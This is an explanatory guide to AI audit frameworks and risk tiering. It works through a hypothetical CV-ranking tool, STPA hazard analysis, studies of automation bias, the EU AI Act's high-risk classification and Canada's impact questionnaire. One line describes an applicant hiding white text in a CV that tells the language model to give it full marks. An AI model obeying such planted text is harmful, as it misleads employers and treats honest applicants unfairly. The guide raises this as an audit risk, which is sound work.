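# Standardised AI audit frameworks with risk tiering: what a repeatable assessment of AI systems should contain

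## What an AI audit is and when one is required

An AI audit assesses an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. An AI audit framework is the fixed procedure an auditor follows, so that the auditor treats different systems comparably and a second auditor could repeat the work. Audits matter most where software helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a hospital bed or a social benefit, because the people affected can rarely see how the decision was made. Many frameworks sort systems into risk tiers by the harm they could do, and a system's tier sets how strictly an auditor assesses it.

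In a hypothetical example, a software company (the provider) builds and sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain (the deployer) uses it to decide which 50 of 2,000 applicants a recruiter will phone. The AI model is the trained component that turns a CV into a score. The AI system includes the model, the software around it, the CVs and job descriptions used as input, the cut-off score the chain has chosen, and the recruiters who follow or ignore the ranking.

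### The vocabulary

"Assessment" is the broadest term, covering any effort to find out the properties of a system or a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the largest AI developers, divides assessment into evaluation and verification. Evaluation measures or characterises something. For example, an evaluator could run 1,000 old CVs through the ranking tool and count how many men and women reach the shortlist. Verification confirms or refutes a particular claim, such as the provider's claim that it removed applicants' names from the training data.

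An audit can draw on both, but it also needs a criterion and an answer. Those shortlist counts become part of an audit when an auditor checks the records behind them, compares them with a limit that everyone knew in advance, and reports whether the tool stays within it. On their own, even careful counts are only a measurement.

Assurance means justified confidence in a claim, and also the work that produces that confidence. The chain's directors have assurance if they can rely on the auditor's report when they tell applicants that the ranking is fair. The assurance level is the degree of that confidence, which Brundage and colleagues tie to the audit's scope, access and methods. A conclusion based on the provider's slides deserves less confidence than one based on the auditor's own tests.

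Certification is a formal statement, usually by an outside body, that a product or a way of working meets a published standard. The provider of the ranking tool might seek a certificate that its management of AI meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management. Conformity assessment is the legal term for the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the product, the provider may do this alone, by testing the product, compiling a technical file and signing a declaration, or may need an outside body.

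People also classify assessments by who does them. In a first-party assessment, the provider examines its own tool. In a second-party assessment, someone with a stake in the deal examines it, as when the supermarket chain tries the tool before buying. In a third-party assessment, the assessors are independent of both companies. Definitions of a third party vary, however. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines it as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that would include a colleague from another department. The stricter definition, which requires independence from both provider and deployer, is the one that matters to an outsider deciding whether to believe the result.

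However, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that outside auditors could often access only a model's outputs, while employees could inspect training data and unfinished versions. Brundage and colleagues want to remove this trade-off between independence and access by giving outside auditors deep, secure access to non-public information, much as financial auditors already have.

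### What the auditor examines

An auditor can examine a model, a system or an organisation, and the choice affects what the conclusion can cover. Raji and colleagues give the example of one algorithm that could identify cats or tumours. The mathematics might be identical in both uses but the risk very different, so an audit of the model alone leaves out most of what determines the harm.

A model audit of the ranking tool might find that its scores predict job performance equally well for older and younger applicants. A system audit could still find a problem, for example if the chain set its cut-off so high that a small difference in scores excludes nearly everyone over 55. An audit of the organisation would examine who may change that cut-off, who reads complaints, and whether anyone has the authority to switch the tool off. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge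 one component and draw a conclusion about the whole. They add that a developer can cause harm with a model it never releases, and tests of public products would not detect that harm.

Audits also differ in the kind of evidence they use. Process audits examine governance and quality management, that is, how people built the system and who checked their work. Outcome audits, also called "technology-oriented audits", examine what the system does. Either can mislead by itself, because a well-run team can produce a tool that discriminates, and good test results don't show whether the team would notice if its next update broke the tool.

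Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a procedure that grades both, and tried it on two real systems, one that tagged business documents in a large private firm and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four employees about the first system and learned that leaders had pushed the project partly to show activity in AI, with little evidence that it was feasible. A designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", which an accuracy score would not have revealed. But the researchers collected no data, performance records or documentation from either system, so the pilots support the interview half of the method and leave the outcome half largely untested.

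The same authors use "audit" for something narrower than their own procedure. Borrowing from business accounting, they distinguish audit from assurance. In their usage, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, and looks for failures to comply. Assurance also covers process, continues throughout the system's life, and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that others use one word for both. Raji and colleagues, for example, use "audit" for work that starts before launch and covers the whole development process. The disagreement is mostly about the attitude an assessor should take. An auditor of the ranking tool needs evidence about both outcomes and process whatever the job is called, so the wider sense of "audit" is more convenient.

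### Where the practice comes from

Modern financial auditing emerged in the 19th century, when investors began sending much more capital across borders, notably to pay for American railroads. When companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors had a problem that AI auditors will recognise. They kept using manual procedures and worked "around the computer", as Raji and colleagues recount. The Equity Funding fraud of the 1970s and new legislation eventually made companies build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly.

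The idea of testing a product against a standard before it reaches the public comes from product safety certification. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, developed such standards over decades, and its UL mark now appears on 22 billion products a year. Under Europe's CE marking, by contrast, manufacturers of most goods test them against agreed standards themselves, keep a technical file, declare compliance and accept legal responsibility. For high-risk products, an accredited outside assessor, called a notified body, must also review the design and run tests. The EU later applied this system to AI.

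Early audits of AI came largely from journalists and academics working from outside. One showed that commercial face-analysis systems had very different error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Findings like this arrived after the product was already in use, and Raji's team, most of them at Google, proposed in 2020 that companies audit their own systems before launch. Their framework has five stages:

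- scoping, where auditors review the system's purpose and whom it might harm
- mapping, where they identify the people involved and the ways the system could fail
- artifact collection, where they gather the documents that development should have produced
- testing
- reflection, where they weigh the results against the organisation's declared principles and decide what to do, which can include abandoning the product

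The paper illustrates its design only with two imaginary clients, so it offers no evidence that the design works. Later frameworks, including the Carnegie Mellon one, nevertheless build on it.

### Why audits come with risk tiers

Raji and colleagues deliberately left open the question of which systems need a full audit, though they called it equally important. The usual answer is risk tiering. The argument for it is that audits are costly and systems differ widely.

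It is easy to underestimate the time and money an audit takes. In the housing pilot, Kim and colleagues interviewed seven people for an hour or two each, but did not collect the data, code and models that their full procedure calls for. Practitioners they consulted worried about the time and money involved and suggested concentrating on high-risk uses. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce some costs but never eliminate them. They also note that costs rise with the assurance level, because an auditor who takes less on trust has more to check.

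Medical regulation illustrates the differences most plainly. In the United States, a tongue depressor belongs to the lowest device class and a deep brain implant to the highest, and nobody would put both through the same review. Raji's two imaginary clients differ about as much in risk. One wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in a photo booth, where the worst result is an annoyed or excluded customer. The other wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a missed case may lead to a child's death and a false alarm may break up a family.

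A weakness of tiering is that someone must assign the tier before the audit has revealed much about the system. Even the photo booth's smile detector turned out, on inspection, to disadvantage autistic people and people from cultures with different smiling habits. This seems a good reason to give low-tier systems a short review instead of none, but not to examine a photo booth as closely as a child-protection tool.

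### Where binding duties stand in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that ties compulsory assessment to risk tiers. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and most of its other rules since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July, postponed the duties that concern auditors most, those for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), lists employment among the stand-alone fields, so the earlier date applies to the ranking tool.

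The delay happened mainly because assessors had few detailed standards to assess systems against. The Act's requirements are general. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail, and a system that conforms to them is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked the standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Member states were also late in setting up the national authorities that the Act relies on.

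The Commission had wanted the duties to apply only after it had confirmed that standards were ready. The Council and the Parliament refused and fixed the dates, which gives companies certainty but means the duties will apply even if the remaining standards aren't ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels mainly gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and so isn't arguing for an earlier start. The criticism about time looks fair, since most of the standards are still missing with a year to go.

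Two details limit what the new dates will achieve. First, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The provider could launch the ranking tool in November 2027, leave the design alone, and go on selling it without a conformity assessment under the Act. (Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, with a deadline of 2 August 2030.) Second, the European Union states in the amendment's recitals that, among stand-alone uses, outside assessors currently handle only biometric systems, such as those for remote identification or emotion recognition. The compulsory assessment of a hiring tool will therefore be first-party, and a supermarket chain that wants an independent opinion will have to arrange it.

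In the United States, binding duties now reach the largest AI developers, including an Illinois law that will require independent audits of them.

### The steps of an audit

Frameworks divide the work differently, and in practice auditors often go back a step when something unexpected turns up. The usual order is roughly this:

1. The auditor describes the system as people will really use it, including its purpose, its users, the people it affects, and the incentives and safeguards around it.
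2. The auditor assigns a risk tier according to the harm the system could do.
3. The tier then determines the criteria, the depth of the work and the access the auditor needs.
4. Testers try the system before deployment, both on ordinary cases and through red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make it fail or cause harm.
5. The auditor reads documents and records and interviews staff to learn whether the organisation's controls, its measures against harm, exist and work.
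6. The auditor records each gap between a criterion and the evidence as a finding, judges how much risk remains after the safeguards, and reports a conclusion with its assurance level.
7. The auditor states how long the conclusion holds and which changes, such as a new model or a different cut-off score, require a fresh assessment.

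## Use, users, incentives and controls as sources of risk

The hypothetical supermarket chain that uses the ranking tool receives 40,000 job applications a year, in about 20 rounds of 2,000. A language model scores every application, and the software shows recruiters only the top quarter, which is 500 in a typical round. Nobody reads the other 30,000 applications each year. From the 500, the recruiters choose 50 people to phone. Their manager expects them to review 60 applications an hour. The chain pays the provider a fee for each person it hires through the tool.

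A system-level risk analysis is meant to cover risks from use, users, incentives and controls, which mostly lie outside the model. The analyst defines the system's boundary, intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the users and the people affected, maps their incentives, lists the controls, and then writes down specific ways harm could happen.

### Drawing the boundary

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method, recommends including within the system boundary whatever the system's designers have some control over. For a nuclear power plant, that includes the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a city, even though the wind matters a great deal to the people living there.

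The provider controls the ranking tool's model and its instructions, while the chain controls the cut-off, the hourly target and the contract. All of these belong inside the audit boundary, because an auditor who looks only at the provider's software will miss the hourly target. The local job market stays outside, even though it affects how much a rejection harms an applicant.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four forms of abstraction error (judging a whole from one of its parts), each of which is easy to imagine in an ordinary sector.

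"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. Developers keep many versions of their models. They adapt some for single customers, and others are internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A bank might submit its mortgage-scoring model, which its lawyers have checked for years, while no one audits a newer model that sets overdraft limits. The auditor's finding about mortgages would be correct, but it would mislead readers about the bank as a whole.

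Configuration drift happens when changes to settings, tools or data make the running system differ from the one the auditor assessed, even if the model itself stays the same. For example, a hospital's sepsis warning tool might pass an audit, and the hospital might then raise the alarm threshold because nurses complain about false alarms. The tool would then miss some patients it would have caught at the old threshold. This is one reason an audit's conclusion should come with conditions.

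Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a benefits office might use a model to flag unusual claims. If a flag only prompts a caseworker to take a second look, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. But the office's payment software suspends any flagged claim, which was sensible when only caseworkers could set flags. If someone connects the model to that software, a family can lose its rent money because its claim was statistically unusual. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities.

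The last error is a mismatch in security boundaries, where a company protects its public product well but leaves more valuable things exposed. For an AI developer, the main target is the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief can use them to run a copy without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading developers. In hiring, the provider might secure its login page but leave 40,000 CVs in a test database that every contractor can open.

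Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the whole company. That seems right for a leading AI developer but excessive for a supermarket chain. An auditor of the ranking tool could get much of the benefit by asking for a list of every system that feeds into hiring decisions and comparing the settings in use with those the provider tested.

### Intended use, misuse and the people involved

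A statement of intended use should be specific enough that someone could violate it. "Supports recruitment" is too vague to exclude any use. "Orders applications for shop-floor jobs so that recruiters read the most suitable first" is specific enough to exclude many uses, and it makes foreseeable misuse easier to see. Some misuse involves no intent to cheat. For example, a regional manager might use old scores to decide whom to promote, or recruiters in a busy week might phone the top 50 applicants without reading any applications. An applicant might also try to cheat by hiding a line of white text in a CV that tells the language model to give it full marks.

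Kim and colleagues list six groups of people: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. Affected communities, which here include the 30,000 people a year whose applications nobody reads, are the easiest to forget because they usually have no contact with the auditor.

Leveson and Thomas suggest asking what each group values and then writing the opposite down as a loss. Their own examples are mostly about aircraft, but they allow any loss that someone with a stake finds unacceptable, and *E-LENS* (2025), which applies the method to AI ethics, counts a loss of fairness. Three losses will do for the ranking tool:

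- L-1: an applicant loses the chance of a job for a reason unrelated to the work
- L-2: an applicant's personal data leaks
- L-3: shops go short of suitable staff

A loss should not mention a cause such as "recruiter error". Naming a suspect this early makes it harder to notice the others.

### Incentives

An incentive map records what each group gains from the system, what it loses from an error, and whether it would find out about the error. Brundage and colleagues would also map the incentives of the people who write the documents an auditor reads. For the ranking tool, the map shows at least four problems.

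The hourly target is the most obvious. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, gives a condition that any real review process has to meet:

$$V \times L \le C$$

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time one review takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. At 60 reviews an hour, the chain has budgeted about 167 hours a year for its 10,000 reviews. If reading an application against the job description takes four minutes, the work needs 667 hours, and the budget covers only 2,500 careful readings. The chain can hire more recruiters, show them fewer applications, or acknowledge that most reviews are cursory.

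The same paper cites evidence that after promotions cut the time patent examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. One user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI tools, similarly said of rushed work, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality."

The provider's fee is a subtler problem. Payment per hire has an advantage, since the provider earns nothing from a ranking that leads to no hires. But the chain has a limited number of vacancies, and one that reopens after three months brings a second fee. The provider therefore has no financial reason to favour applicants who will stay, and a weak reason to favour those who won't. The auditor can record this incentive whether or not the provider acts on it.

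Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, is testing this kind of payment on a large scale. In the WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, private companies use AI to help decide whether patients may have certain procedures. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the companies' pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim. As safeguards, a clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. Within three months, however, the government had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denial.

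*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) goes further, describing widespread delays and denials of care, with reports of harm to patients. Cohen writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that sued to obtain the records. Neither account shows that the payment rule caused the problems, and new programmes often start with backlogs. Still, the appeal safeguard has an obvious gap, because a company loses no money when a patient who should have won an appeal gives up.

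Applicants have incentives too. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models rate CVs higher when a language model wrote them, especially when they wrote the CVs themselves. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Once applicants learn this, they have good reason to find out which model the chain uses, and the ranking will then partly measure whether they have found out.

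Finally, the manager who set the target faces almost no consequences when the tool rejects someone who would have been excellent. No figure in any report changes, and all the harm falls on the applicant, whereas a shop complains within weeks if the tool lets through a bad hire. A manager who sees only the bad hires will sensibly push for speed and a stricter cut-off. The remedy is to make mistaken rejections visible, for instance by having recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications.

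### Whether people correct the machine

Companies often respond to such concerns by saying that a person makes the final decision. How much that helps depends on automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. According to the report, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

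*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the ranking tool, in which 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four of the five were qualified, two of them White and two not, so participants had about a minute for each qualified candidate, which is the pace the supermarket chain demands. With no AI advice, or with balanced advice, they favoured the two groups about equally. When the advice had a moderate racial bias, at levels the researchers had measured in real language models, participants' choices tracked it closely. When the bias was extreme, they chose the group favoured by the advice up to 90% of the time. Some participants shifted towards the advice even though they rated it as poor.

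The study used online participants rather than professional recruiters. It also made the qualified candidates equally good, so the CVs gave participants no strong reason to disagree. Both features probably inflate the effect.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. Some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, others from one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the second group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its advice just as often as the first group followed the fair AI's. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode it to suit their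 own preferences. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. The survey's explanation is that many of the other participants were online workers with no reason to check the advice carefully. That is plausible but not very reassuring here, because a recruiter with a target of 60 an hour also has little reason to check carefully.

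Expertise doesn't fully protect users from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%. The AI was simulated, and after ten correct suggestions to build trust, it was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so the figures don't carry over directly to a real clinic.

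Several obvious remedies for automation bias look weak. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that showing the AI's reasons does not consistently reduce the bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked readings of emissions tables that were presented as the work of an AI, and a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Participants rejected fewer readings when they had to type in the right value for each one they rejected. This suggests that recruiters who must justify every override in writing will make fewer overrides, although in this experiment the extra step also reduced needless corrections and hardly changed overall accuracy.

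The kind of error mattered more. Participants caught 82% of garbled figures but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules. Similarly, a recruiter will probably notice a CV that the software has scrambled, but a recruiter who sees one application at a time will find it much harder to notice that the software marks down career breaks.

More overriding isn't always better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of a real recruitment platform, found that recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and fairer still when recruiters deliberated more. But *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations got worse hires on average. Counting overrides doesn't show whether recruiters' corrections are good,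 so an auditor also needs to test the review process.

### Listing the controls

The chain has four documented controls: recruiters review the top quarter, the provider tests the tool for bias once a year, applicants can complain by email, and the head of human resources can switch the tool off. The auditor notes which loss each control addresses, who carries it out and what it depends on.

This is quick and often shows that controls are weaker than they seemed. The complaints address works only if applicants know that software ranked them. The bias test means little if the provider ran it with a different cut-off. Recruiter review cannot help the 30,000 people below the cut-off. Even above it, human review is weak evidence unless people have the time, authority and information to correct the system, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* argues. A log full of clicks doesn't show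 that the review is effective, because people can stay busy with an AI tool without thinking about its output, as the interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* showed.

Auditors can start from a catalogue published by the UK's National Audit Office (NAO) and five other national audit offices. It turns AI-specific risks into checklists for each stage of a system's life, and comes with a tool that sets out the controls an auditor should expect. For human review, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends setting clear rules on when to override the AI and giving decision-makers data on their own past decisions. Checklists help auditors spot missing controls, but are less good at showing how controls that are all in place can still fail together.

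### STPA, a method for finding harm scenarios

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method taught in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, takes actions, receives feedback, and forms a belief about what is going on. Harm can follow when that belief is wrong, even if every part works. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold for landing. The computer receives a signal that the craft has touched down and disables the thrusters in mid-air.

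The analysis has four steps. The analyst begins with the losses and derives hazards from them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the ranking tool, one hazard is that the hiring process excludes a qualified applicant for a reason unrelated to the job (H-1, which leads to L-1 and L-3). "The ranking is unfair" would be a poor hazard because it does not specify what counts as unfair.

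The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. The manager sets the target and the cut-off, and sees figures on speed and vacancies filled. Recruiters control the phone list and see the top quarter. The provider controls the model and sees how many people the chain hires. The diagram shows that nobody gets feedback about the 30,000 rejected applicants.

In the third step the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, here with examples from the ranking tool:

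- Someone fails to take the action. A recruiter does not override the ranking when a career break has pushed a qualified applicant down the list.
- Someone takes it when they shouldn't. A recruiter moves an applicant up because they went to the same school.
- Someone takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order. A recruiter rescues an application after the chain has filled the job.
- Someone stops too soon or carries on too long. The manager checks rankings for three months and then stops, while the provider keeps updating the model.

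Leveson and Thomas call these categories provably complete, but this applies to the types of action, and an analyst can still miss circumstances that matter. To reduce that risk, they require every entry to have five parts: who acts, the type of error, the action, the context, and the hazard it leads to. In the first example, the recruiter (who) does not provide (type) an override (action) when a career break has lowered a qualified applicant's rank (context), which leads to H-1 (hazard). The context must be the actual situation, not what the recruiter believes, because mistaken beliefs are causes, which come next. The analyst records the entry even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail. Auditors use the term "inherent risk" for risk before safeguards.

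The fourth step is to explain why the unsafe action might happen. The recruiter may have poor instructions or be under pressure from another controller, the manager with the hourly target. The recruiter may also believe that the tool marks down only weak applicants, and receive no feedback that would correct this belief. Or the recruiter may act correctly but to no effect, for example if the software drops the override when the list refreshes.

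Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the older and more familiar alternative. Engineers list each component, ask how it could fail, trace the effects, and usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. FMEA would be a good way to find out what happens when the software that reads CVs can't open a file, but it is much less likely to identify the hourly target as a risk, because a recruiter who meets the target hasn't failed at anything.

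Leveson, who developed STPA, says controlled studies show that it finds more causal scenarios than older techniques. The extra scenarios may not be important, and they take time to work through. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with machine-learning components, calls the method labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and notes that engineers use it mainly where lives are at stake. For the ranking tool, a reasonable compromise is to apply STPA to the few decisions that determine who gets a phone call, and FMEA to the software that handles the files.

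### Three rows of the risk register

A risk register records each scenario with its cause, the people it harms, the control that should deal with it, and the evidence that would show whether the control works. The three rows below are for the ranking tool and list the controls the chain ought to have, which differ from those it has now.

| Scenario | Cause | Who is harmed | Control | Evidence needed |
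|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks people with career breaks too low, and recruiters go along with it | The model treats gaps in employment as a bad sign; recruiters have one minute per application | Parents, carers and people who have been ill | A slower target, and clear rules on when to override the ranking | Review times; overrides and their outcomes; a trial with deliberately misranked applications |
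| Qualified applicants fall below the cut-off and no person ever sees them | Recruiters see only the top quarter; the model prefers CVs that a language model wrote | Rejected applicants, especially those who wrote their own CVs; shops short of good staff | Each month, recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores | Share of the sample that deserved a call, by group; records of what the chain changed as a result |
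| An update favours applicants who are easy to hire but soon leave | The provider earns a fee per hire and can change the model without asking | Steadier applicants who rank lower; the chain, which pays again for each replacement | Part of the fee falls due only after six months in the job; the chain approves every update | The contract; the log of updates; rankings of the same applications before and after an update; staff turnover by rank |

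The register has no column for likelihood because STPA is a worst-case method and doesn't estimate it. For the second row, nobody at the chain could even guess the likelihood, because nobody has ever read a rejected application. The auditor can already say how serious each harm would be and how many people it could reach, which is enough to start placing the tool in a risk tier.

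## How a system is placed in a risk tier

A tiering rule uses information like that in the ranking tool's risk register to assign a system to a class, such as "high-risk" or "Level III". Regulators and researchers have tried lists of uses, scored questionnaires, formulas, and thresholds for quantities such as the computing power used to train a model. These rules can put the same tool in different tiers, mainly because they differ in how they treat rare but severe harms and in how much credit they give a system for its safeguards.

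### The EU's list of uses

Under the EU's AI Act, nobody calculates a score. The tier depends mainly on what the provider intends the system for, and the provider can find it by answering five questions in order:

1. Does Article 5 prohibit the practice? If so, nobody may sell or use the system for it, unless an exception applies.
2. Is the system a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I and needs an outside conformity assessment? If so, it is high-risk under Article 6(1).
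3. Does the intended purpose include a use on the list in Annex III? If not, the system is not high-risk.
4. Does the system profile people, meaning that it processes personal data to evaluate such things as their health, reliability or performance at work? If so, it is high-risk.
5. Does the system meet at least one of the four exemption conditions in Article 6(3)? If so, the provider may treat it as not high-risk. If not, it is high-risk.

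Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area are treated as high-risk. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), gives the example of education, where software that awards a grade is typically high-risk but software that gives pupils feedback as they learn generally isn't.

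The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed advice on these questions. The draft was due on 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and the Commission published it on 19 May 2026. Consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines won't be binding, but Freshfields expects them to shape how authorities supervise the Act.

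Under the draft, a provider cannot easily avoid the third question with careful wording. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing presents the product as suitable for almost anything. A deployer can also take on a provider's legal duties by giving a harmless system a high-risk purpose. If the supermarket chain bought a chatbot for writing emails and began using it to rank applicants, the chain could become legally responsible as the provider.

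The four exemption conditions cover systems that do no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as flagging contradictions in a recruiter's finished notes
- detect patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it
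- prepare for an assessment, such as indexing applications so that recruiters can search them

The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. It also says that nobody needs to judge separately whether the system is dangerous, since the conditions determine this. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies and must write down its reasons before launch. An authority can later overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

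Profiling can make a system high-risk even if it looks harmless. For instance, software that checks recruiters' past decisions for inconsistencies might meet the third condition, but it becomes high-risk if it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

The ranking tool is clearly high-risk. Article 5 doesn't prohibit ranking applicants, and the tool isn't part of a regulated product, but Annex III lists recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. No exemption is available because the tool profiles people, using personal data to predict how well they would do a job. Even without profiling, it would probably fail the exemption conditions, as the Commission considers scoring and ranking more than a procedural task. The draft includes an almost identical example, software that ranks candidates for recruiters who are free to override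 it. The Commission calls that software high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision.

A list like this is quick to apply and fairly predictable, but it is coarse. The ranking tool would be in the same tier if it handled 40 applications a year instead of 40,000. The list can also miss harmful uses. For example, it doesn't cover software that helps private landlords choose tenants unless the software also scores the tenants' credit, even though a mistake could leave a family without a home.

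The Commission often explains the Act with a pyramid of four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Gasiola's *Rebuilding the pyramid* argues that this picture is misleading. The "limited" level covers transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and these apply alongside the other tiers. A chatbot that interviews job applicants could be high-risk and also subject to this duty. The pyramid also leaves out systems that are listed in Annex III but qualify for an exemption, even though their providers still have some duties.

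### Splitting a system into modules

Since the exemptions cover small clerical tasks, a provider might try to split one high-risk system into several exempt ones. For example, it could sell the ranking tool as three products: one that converts each CV into a standard table, one that marks which of the job's requirements appear in the table, and one that sorts the tables by number of marks. Each product sounds clerical, but together they rank 2,000 applicants and hide 1,500 of them.

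The European Commission treats a combination of modules as a single system whenever their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The same applies to AI agents that each carry out one step of a larger task. Within such a system, a module that would be exempt on its own stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed the decision. For example, a converter that makes CVs easier for recruiters to read could be exempt, but not if its output were used to rank candidates.

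This seems the right approach, because applicants experience the combined result. It is harder to apply when three unrelated companies sell the modules and the supermarket chain connects them, because no provider intended to make a ranking tool. The rule about deployers who change a system's purpose would probably make the chain responsible, which is logical but not what most supermarkets would expect.

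### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they use software to make or support an administrative decision about a client. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If R is the risk score and M the mitigation score, the rule is:

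$$\text{Current score} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 \\ 0.85R & \text{if } M \ge 0.8 \times 77 \end{cases}$$

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above 75%.

The supermarket chain is a private company, so the ranking tool has no level under the Canadian rules. For comparison, suppose a federal agency used the same software to choose applicants for a subsidised training course. The scores below are invented.

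| Area | Maximum | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | Applicants include disadvantaged groups, and some may try to trick the software |
| System | 17 | 9 | An outside company built it |
| Algorithm | 15 | 11 | Nobody can fully explain a score |
| Decision | 8 | 5 | The decision affects access to a public benefit |
| Impact | 52 | 26 | Rejection can cost an applicant income, but they can apply again |
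| Data | 55 | 32 | CVs contain a lot of personal information |
| Total | 169 | 95 | |

The result is 95/169, or 56%, which is Level III. If the agency then earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%, its score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points it would stay at Level III, so a single point, perhaps for one more consultation, can change the level.

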